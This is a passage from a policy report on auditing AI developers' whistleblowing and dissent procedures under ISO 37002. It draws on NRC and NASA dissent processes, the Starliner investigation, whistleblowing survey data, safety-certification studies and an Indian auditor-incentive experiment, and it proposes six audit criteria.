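Neither procedure suits every reporter. NASA's joint presentation requires the dissenter to face the manager they disagree with. The NRC doesn't accept anonymous opinions under this programme, but it lets a manager or the programme's head submit an opinion for someone who wants to stay confidential. A developer's whistleblowing function could submit an engineer's opinion in the same way.

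A greater weakness is that these procedures start late. NRC staff can file a differing professional opinion only after the agency has settled its position, and they have to use a separate "non-concurrence" process for drafts. According to Hyde and colleagues, NASA's process also applies only once someone has made a decision. In the summer of 2024, engineers were debating whether two astronauts should fly home from the International Space Station on Boeing's Starliner, which had suffered thruster failures on the way there. The Space Review reported rumours of formal dissents, but officials said there was nothing to dissent from because nobody had reached a decision. An AI developer can't easily take back a model once customers have it, so its procedure has to start while the decision is still open.

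### How the procedures work in practice

There is little public evidence that dissent channels change decisions. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of US agencies' channels by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, found few public success stories. This is weak evidence that the channels fail, since an agency that quietly corrects a mistake has little reason to announce it. The review also distinguishes channels that only make leaders aware of dissent from those that try to resolve it, and it found the second kind mostly in agencies where the disputes are technical.

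The NRC has had to fix its programme repeatedly. Its Inspector General audited an earlier version in 2000, and a special panel evaluated the process in 2001 and 2002. A later NRC project collected staff complaints about the dissent procedures and recommended ways to address the most common and most important ones. The NRC also used its 2023 directive to respond to a 2018 study of reprisal and of whether staff felt discouraged from raising concerns. Few companies examine their channels this often, but the repeated reviews suggest that a detailed procedure doesn't by itself make people comfortable using it.

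The NRC's process for differing professional opinions is also slow. The agency aims to decide an opinion within 135 business days and an appeal within 77. If the submitter takes the full 15 business days to file the appeal, the total is 227 business days, or about 45 weeks. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a dispute over the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators had exploded during a test. The NRC let the owner keep the reactor running for up to 62 days with the other generator, and staff filed differing professional opinions against this. Under the current goal of 135 business days, a decision on such an objection could come about four months after the 62 days had ended.

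The best evidence about NASA's process comes from Starliner. In February 2026 the agency released a 312-page investigation report, which drew on 66 interviews to describe how the organisation behaved. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that interviewees described yelling in meetings, and that some felt they had to prove the spacecraft was unsafe when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. The management team's meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case managers decided on the crew's return at one of them.

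NASA had Formal Dissent and independent Technical Authorities at the time of the Starliner failure. Yet investigators found that the Technical Authorities, among others, felt that managers undervalued or ignored their input. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, quotes an interviewee who described people saying, "Why bother? He's driving in one direction and that's what he wants."

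The formal structure may still have helped. The investigators say it took "governance intervention" to ensure that engineers analysed more data before the final decision, and NASA then brought Starliner back without its crew. This is one case, and the interviewees already knew the outcome. But it shows that an organisation can have good rules for dissent while its specialists still feel that managers aren't listening.

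An auditor shouldn't treat a lack of formal dissents as agreement. Hyde and colleagues use the word "churn" for disagreements that drag on, and say the most common kind occurs after a programme has accepted a risk, when people still strongly disagree but nobody files a dissent to force a resolution. A backward trace could find these disagreements, which a count of formal dissents would miss.

### Six criteria for an AI developer

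With the company's agreement, an auditor could add the following criteria to an ISO 37002 audit.

| Added criterion | Based on | Major nonconformity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The file contains a short written summary of the disagreement, and the person who raised it has agreed that the summary is accurate | NRC and NASA | The summary omits a fact that could change the decision, and that person never saw it |
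| 2. Staff know in advance who will make the decision and when, and the file shows when that person received the summary | The Starliner findings | The decision-maker approved the release without having received it |
| 3. Someone who did not produce or approve the disputed work, and does not manage the person who raised the concern, reviews it; if time runs out, the decision paper states this | NRC | The reviewer approved the original work, or the paper implies a review that never happened |
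| 4. The first page of the decision paper lists every unresolved disagreement, or names the person who asked the test teams and found none | NRC, made stricter | A backward trace finds a disagreement that the company knew about and the paper left out |
| 5. The decision-maker answers each disagreement in writing before the decision takes effect, with reasons that an uninvolved reader can follow | NRC and NASA | There is no answer, or it doesn't address the point |
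| 6. The person who raised the concern can appeal to the next level and then to a board committee, which answers before the release or explains why it did not wait | NRC and NASA | A manager blocks the appeal, or nobody answers it |

The criteria should apply only to specific concerns about potentially severe harm, and only while the disputed decision is still open. If the engineer wants their identity kept confidential, the whistleblowing function can agree on the summary with them and present it.

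The fourth criterion requires someone to go and ask. NASA's *Dissenting Opinions*, a page from the agency's safety office, similarly says that managers should seek out dissent, and notes that some past mishaps followed technically sound objections that decision-makers never heard. An auditor could also use the second and fifth criteria to check whether OpenAI meets its stated aim of making sure the right decision-makers have sufficient information.

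None of the criteria gives staff a veto, since an executive can answer the engineer's summary and still release the model.

### Whether this would slow decisions or flood the board

The criteria include the NRC's safeguards but not its timetable of 135 business days for a panel, which may be too slow for a developer that releases a model every few weeks. The NRC also has a faster option, rapid resolution, in which the submitter usually meets the decision-maker to look for a solution, with a target of 10 business days. At NASA, the director of a research centre can request an expedited hearing at any level.

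The company could fit all the steps for the engineer's concern into one week. On Monday, the engineer and a case handler agree on a half-page summary and send it to the executive. An independent reviewer compares the two model versions on Tuesday and Wednesday. The executive answers on Thursday morning, which leaves a day for an appeal before the release on Friday. If the reviewer needs longer, the executive can still approve the release, but has to write down why it was safe to go ahead without the result.

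Writing a disagreement down can also save time. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, preparing the issue jointly helps managers at the next level decide more efficiently, because they receive both positions in an orderly form. But a formal procedure can also cause delay, and Hyde and colleagues list even the threat of a formal dissent as a cause. A developer could reduce this problem by setting a deadline for written objections before each release, with an exception for problems staff discover later.

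Some releases would still be slower. Russ DeLoach, who led NASA's safety office during the Starliner debate, accepted that combating "organizational silence" might mean the agency sometimes did not move very fast. For an AI developer, the delay would mostly affect releases that have drawn a specific and serious objection, and waiting a few days is worthwhile if the objection might be right.

The number of concerns should be manageable too. If 12 of a company's 40 concerns in a year met the threshold and 3 went to appeal, decision-makers would receive six pages of summaries and a board committee would hear three cases. The NRC has thousands of staff, and its charts show no more than about 25 non-concurrences a year from 2007 to 2019. This suggests the workload would be manageable, but the low number may also mean that some staff don't feel free to object.

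AI developers might receive more such opinions, because many of their staff reportedly doubt that the strongest internal models are safe to release. The NRC's rules also help keep the number manageable. Several people can file one opinion together, and the agency doesn't reopen an issue it has already considered without significant new information. If two hundred researchers had the same objection to a model, they could file it together, and the people who decide would have only one summary to read.

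The effort spent reviewing a disagreement should also match the stakes. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025), from a think tank that promotes advanced nuclear power, argues that the agency must hear differing views without letting them take up disproportionate resources. A developer could assign one reviewer for a day in most cases and keep a three-person panel for disputes about its models' most dangerous capabilities. The board committee would normally see only appeals. But if thirty separate, specific concerns about a release were still unanswered the day before it, the committee should hear at once. A one-page list would be enough to start.

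## How well conformity with a management standard predicts practice

Tracing concerns to decisions takes time and needs the company's cooperation. An audit would take much less work if conformity with ISO 37002 were a good sign that concerns reach decision-makers. No published study seems to have tested this, at AI developers or anywhere else. The nearest evidence on ISO 37002 is a set of self-assessments. Researchers have compared certified companies with uncertified ones for standards whose results, such as injuries, are easier to count.

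### What organisations report about themselves

Vandekerckhove designed the self-assessment tool, called SUSA, for people who run whistleblowing systems and want to compare them with ISO 37002, the ICC guidelines and the EU Directive. It is free and anonymous. People used it 445 times between its launch in September 2024 and the end of August 2025, and Vandekerckhove analysed the 126 responses that were at least 90% complete.

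About 80% of the respondents' organisations operated at least partly in the EU, and more than a third had 5,000 or more workers. Nobody checked the answers, and Vandekerckhove says there is no way to tell how representative they are. Someone who spends 45 minutes on a voluntary assessment probably cares about whistleblowing more than most, so the figures may overstate how well organisations in general perform. But anonymous users had little reason to exaggerate, and some may have tried the tool because their system had problems.

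The table groups some of the answers by the stage of the plan-do-check-act loop they roughly belong to.

| Stage | What the respondent reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Someone is responsible for protecting whistleblowers | 67% |
| Plan | The organisation has a documented set of protective measures | 52% |
| Plan | It has a documented process for compensating a whistleblower who suffers harm | 27% |
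| Do | It always acknowledges a report within seven days | 55.2% |
| Do | It gives further feedback within three months | 44.1% |
| Do | It assesses the risk of retaliation during triage | 60% |
| Do | It later reviews the protective measures with the whistleblower | 39.5% |
| Check | It has a documented process for evaluating the system | 50.9% |
| Check | It evaluates whether corrective actions worked | 31.7% |

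Both deadlines come from the Directive, not ISO. More worryingly, about 45% gave further feedback only at the end of the process, however long it took, and 11% gave none. Of the respondents, 17.6% did not know how often their organisation met the seven-day limit for acknowledgement.

Formal arrangements for protecting whistleblowers can differ widely from practice. Two-thirds of organisations had made someone responsible for protection, but only about two-fifths went back to the whistleblower to review how it was working. An auditor who checked only job descriptions would pass many organisations that skip this review, but could find the omission by interviewing whistleblowers.

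Conflicts of interest follow a similar pattern. About 65% of organisations kept a list of the people authorised to deal with cases, and 77% of those could change the list to avoid a conflict. So only about half of the sample could use such a list to remove a head of safety from a case about that person's own decision.

Some of the favourable answers may also be guesses. Sixty-nine respondents said their organisation always acknowledged reports within seven days, but only 57 said it used acknowledgement times to evaluate the system. At least 12 respondents therefore reported a perfect record on something their organisation did not evaluate. Those organisations may have had the dates in their case software, but an auditor should ask to see them.

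### Board access, mandate and culture

Among the governance questions, Vandekerckhove found the strongest link between board access, good resources and a strong mandate. Each could support the others; for example, a board that hears from the head of the function every quarter is more likely to approve another investigator. But the same person answered all three questions, and someone who is happy in the job may rate everything highly, which could create an association even if the three were largely unrelated.

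Vandekerckhove also compared the function's freedom to make its own decisions with how respondents saw the culture at different levels of the organisation. The rank correlation (1 if two rankings match exactly, 0 if they are unrelated) was 0.564 for middle management, 0.439 for the work floor and 0.247 for the top. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation the two rankings have in common, which is about 32% for middle management but only 6% for the top.

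This is discouraging for an auditor of an AI developer, because senior executives usually approve releases. A whistleblowing function could be free to open any case and have the respect of every team leader, while the executives give it little attention.

The weak link may partly reflect how Vandekerckhove measured culture. The tool's questions for the two lower levels come from established research scales, such as one on whether people feel safe taking risks in front of their team. Vandekerckhove measured the top level using answers about whether executives and the board support the whistleblowing policy in their communications. An executive can praise the policy at staff meetings without ever answering an engineer's concern. The correlations also don't show whether the independence or the culture came first. An independent function may improve the culture, as Vandekerckhove suggests, but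 managers who already welcome bad news may also be more willing to give the function its independence.

### Organisations that never check

Vandekerckhove's main criticism is that organisations are getting better at planning and running their systems but still neglect to check and improve them. The claim that they are getting better is based on an impression from working with organisations, since the tool has only one year of data. The claim that they neglect checking and improvement has more support. Only 38% of organisations used whistleblowers' feedback when evaluating the system, 34% looked at information about retaliation, and 31% looked at what happened to whistleblowers' jobs.

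The contrast between the stages is less sharp than Vandekerckhove suggests. Fewer than half of organisations gave feedback within three months, which is part of running the system, and barely a quarter had a process for compensation, which is part of planning. Checking is still especially important to an auditor, because an organisation that doesn't check can't know whether its staff follow its procedures, and its claim to conform to ISO 37002 then rests mostly on what it intended.

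Vandekerckhove describes whistleblowing officers as lonely because they are solely responsible for how the organisation responds to reports. To remedy this, he suggests a yearly review with other departments, covering what people reported, what went wrong without anyone reporting it, how whistleblowers experienced the process and what made cases difficult.

At an AI developer, the second of these questions could be very useful. Suppose the head of testing says at the review that the company had to repeat three safety tests last year because of errors, and the whistleblowing officer has a report about only one. The two of them can then find out whether anyone noticed the other errors before the release and, if so, whom they told. An auditor should ask for the minutes of the latest review and check whether anyone from the release process attended.

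### Where people take a concern first

Most people do not first raise a concern through a whistleblowing channel. *Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2017) examines 1,000 cases from 2009 and 2010 in the files of Public Concern at Work, a British charity that advises people who want to report wrongdoing. The charity's advisers had recorded what each caller had already done. In 868 cases the caller had raised the concern at least once before calling, and in 484 at least twice.

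Vandekerckhove's later book says that nine in ten first went to their direct manager, but in the original figures 90% first raised the concern somewhere inside the organisation, and 52% raised it with their line manager. Only 8.6% went outside first, which is probably the source of the 8% that Vandekerckhove mentioned to GAN Integrity.

The table shows where callers took their concerns. The last column gives the share of first attempts after which the caller had high hopes of an investigation or said the wrongdoing had stopped.

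| Recipient | First attempts | Second attempts | Promising result after first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | 52% | 14% | 11% |
| Higher management | 22% | 33% | 20% |
| Specialist channel, such as audit, compliance or a hotline | 4% | 10% | 38% |
| Regulator | 4% | 11% | 53% |

According to the later book, the most common result was neglect. In 62% of cases, the notes did not mention how management had treated the caller. Vandekerckhove and Phillips infer that these callers rang mainly because raising the concern had not worked, rather than because of retaliation.

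People whose manager fixes the problem have no reason to call an advice line, so the sample contains far too many failures to show that line managers mishandle nearly nine in ten concerns. The figures for specialist channels and regulators are also uncertain, because they come from only 21 and 19 first attempts. The order in which people approached recipients is more useful, although it also excludes people who succeeded at once.

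Specialist channels received about 107 (7%) of the callers' 1,516 attempts, so at most about one caller in eight used such a channel. An audit confined to formal channels would therefore have missed most of the callers, although all of them had told somebody.

Measuring delay from the portal report would understate it in many cases, because the reporter has already told someone else. Suppose an engineer tells a line manager on Monday that a safety test used the wrong model version, tells a director on Wednesday, and reports it through the portal on Thursday evening. The release goes ahead on Friday morning. According to the case file, the company had one night to react, but it actually had four days. The intake form should therefore ask whom the reporter has already told and when, and the auditor should measure delay from the earliest of those dates.

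The earlier attempts affect confidentiality too. Of the 66 cases that ended with a specialist channel, only 12 had started there. Vandekerckhove and Phillips advise people who run these channels to assume that others already know who the whistleblower is.

These cases are old, and 29% of the callers worked in health or care, so AI researchers may behave differently. Professionals such as doctors and accountants used a specialist channel for 15% of their second attempts, compared with 10% for callers overall, and a software engineer may object in a shared document before talking to anyone. Employers may also have improved. The charity, now called Protect, reports that more callers in 2025 said their employer had begun investigating, though it considers change slow. These differences don't make it likely that an AI developer's portal receives most of its staff's concerns.

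### Certification and injuries

ISO 37002 has no agreed measure of success, whereas health and safety standards can be judged by injuries, which are countable and which employers often have to report. OHSAS 18001, the basis for today's ISO 45001, was a management system standard like ISO 37002 and set no maximum number of injuries.

Certified workplaces could have fewer injuries because safer workplaces are more likely to seek certification, which researchers call selection, or because certification makes workplaces safer. In either case, a customer choosing a supplier can use the certificate as a sign of a safer workplace. A government deciding whether to make certification compulsory needs evidence that certification itself improves safety, because selection disappears once every workplace has to take part.

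*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) found both in the United States. The study combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with official injury data for individual workplaces. Workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. The study estimated the effect of certification by matching certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and comparing how the two groups changed over time.

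Suppose injuries fell from 50 a year to 36 in the certified group and from 50 to 45 in the matched group. The matched group's drop of five presumably had other causes, such as better machinery across the industry. That leaves a drop of nine to attribute to certification, which is 20% of the 45 injuries expected without it. Viswanathan and colleagues estimated the same 20% reduction in injury and illness cases, and a 24% reduction in cases in which the worker had to change jobs or restrict their duties.

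The method can't rule out every other explanation. A new site manager might both apply for certification and replace dangerous equipment, and the estimated effect of certification would then include the effect of replacing the equipment.

Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, reached a different result. They used national registers to compare 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 that did not, between 2010 and 2018. Two years before certification, the adopters already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents. Three years after certification, their risk was 15% lower, almost the same. They also found no fall in reportable accidents overall.

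This looks like selection without any effect, but Dyreborg and colleagues point out that companies may make their improvements while preparing for certification. If they start more than two years before certification, the 14% already includes the benefit, and a comparison that begins at the two-year point will miss it. Similarly, a developer that knows an ISO 37002 audit is coming next year may appoint case handlers and clear its backlog beforehand.

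A third study suggests that the effect depends on the kind of company. Macpherson and colleagues matched 346 Ontario firms that had certified their safety systems with 310 that had not. The rate of injuries that kept people off work fell 28% more in the certified firms. The benefit was greatest in construction, larger firms and firms certified more recently. They found no effect in small firms or outside construction, and warned that selection they could not measure might explain part of the result even in construction.

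Poor performers can also be more likely to seek certification. In Spain, OHSAS 18001 has been more common in industries with worse accident records, perhaps because companies in those industries had a greater need to show that they managed safety well. A developer might likewise commission a whistleblowing audit after a scandal, so agreeing to one isn't always a sign of a well-run company.

### Certificates without practice

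Research on ISO 14001, the environmental standard, helps explain why the results vary. Some companies want the certificate mainly for their reputation and do little to implement the standard. In a comparison of facilities, certified ones as a group did not have significantly better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Certified facilities that had implemented the standard well did perform better, but those that had implemented it poorly were no different from uncertified ones.

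Outside pressure can produce this kind of adoption. *ISO 9000*, a study of how managers and employees regard the quality standards of that name, notes that managers often have to adopt them without really knowing what the standards require. A whistleblowing officer who has to make the company conform to ISO 37002 before a large customer signs a contract may be in a similar position. The officer can write a policy and buy a portal within a month, but can't teach fifty managers in that time what to do when an engineer brings them bad news.

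Companies that implement the standard well and those that implement it badly both have the required documents, so an auditor needs other evidence to tell them apart. The auditor can learn more by asking a case handler they have never met to explain, without notes, what they would do with a concern about a release due that Friday. If the handler has to look up who approves releases, the company has probably not put much of its procedure into practice.

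### Who chooses and pays the auditor

All of this assumes that auditors report what they find. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested that assumption in Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting plants must hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year.

The system's written rules included good safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban them for false reports. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors had apparently not taken all the measurements.

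The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half stayed in the existing system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

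Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution limit, and many reported figures were just below it. The changes cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly in the reformed one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring better auditors. The plants then reduced their pollution, the dirtiest ones the most.

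Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment can't show how much depended on who paid. The reported readings jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but this comparison was not randomised. The researchers also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. For instance, if plants could still choose their auditor, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would get more work even if a central fund paid.

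For an AI developer, the closest equivalent would be an outside body, such as a regulator or a group of large customers, that chooses the auditor and sets a fee high enough to cover reading every case file. A second team would then recheck some of the files. Suppose the auditor has wrongly passed 5 of the company's 40 files and the second team rechecks 8 at random. The chance that it picks at least one of the five is about 69%, which should concern an auditor who wants to be hired again.

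The rechecks would have to cover facts, because two honest auditors can disagree about whether an executive's answer dealt with a concern, while two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar readings. If the auditors' pay depended on agreeing, they might settle on whatever answer seemed safest. The second team can more usefully check when the executive received the concern, whether the summary mentioned the wrong model version, and whether a written answer exists.

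Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while very few firms are likely to understand both whistleblowing and AI testing. The plants also had a strong reason to respond to honest audits, because the regulator could fine them or cut off their electricity. An AI developer that fails an ISO 37002 audit may face no penalty beyond a critical report.

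### Whether these findings apply to AI developers

The case for applying these findings to AI developers is that they are mostly about how organisations behave. ISO 37002 has the same structure as ISO's current safety and environmental standards, and an AI developer can adopt a procedure for show as easily as a factory can. An auditor whom a developer chooses and pays has much the same reason to be lenient as one in Gujarat. The absence of accredited certification may even make adoption a better sign that a developer wants the system to work, because following a guideline brings less publicity than getting a certificate.

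However, certification also brings regular visits from outsiders, and those visits may have caused some of the improvement in safety. A developer that adopts ISO 37002 privately can let its procedures lapse without anybody noticing. So even if the 20% reduction in injuries is right, there is little reason to expect a similar benefit from an uncertified guideline.

Success is also harder to measure, because a fall in whistleblowing reports, unlike a fall in injuries, is not always an improvement. A study of ISO 37002 would need an outcome such as the share of safety concerns that the decision-maker answered before release. No developer publishes that figure, and the Future of Life Institute's scores can't replace it because they measure policies and survey answers.

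Even with the right data, there are too few AI developers for this kind of research. Dyreborg and colleagues compared more than 13,000 workplaces, whereas the institute graded only nine AI developers in 2026, so no statistical method could find a good match for each. Researchers could instead study many releases within a few companies, or compare the concerns raised before and after a company changed its procedure.

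The more basic difficulty is that an average is a poor guide to what happens to any one concern. Suppose that companies conforming to ISO 37002 deliver 80% of serious safety concerns to the decision-maker in time, and other companies deliver 60%. A customer choosing between two developers would then be right to prefer the one that conforms. But if that developer's staff raised 40 such concerns in a year, 8 would still arrive too late or not at all. A one-third improvement would be excellent for most workplace hazards, but it is less comforting if one of those 8 concerns is about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

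AI developers also change quickly. The injury studies followed workplaces for years, and a factory's main hazards may change little in that time. Anthropic revised its whistleblowing policy within about three months of publishing it, and a developer can replace its release committee between two models. An audit based on spring releases may describe a process that no longer exists by autumn. The audit report should therefore name the releases and the version of the release procedure that the evidence comes from, and the company should tell anyone relying on the report when that procedure changes.
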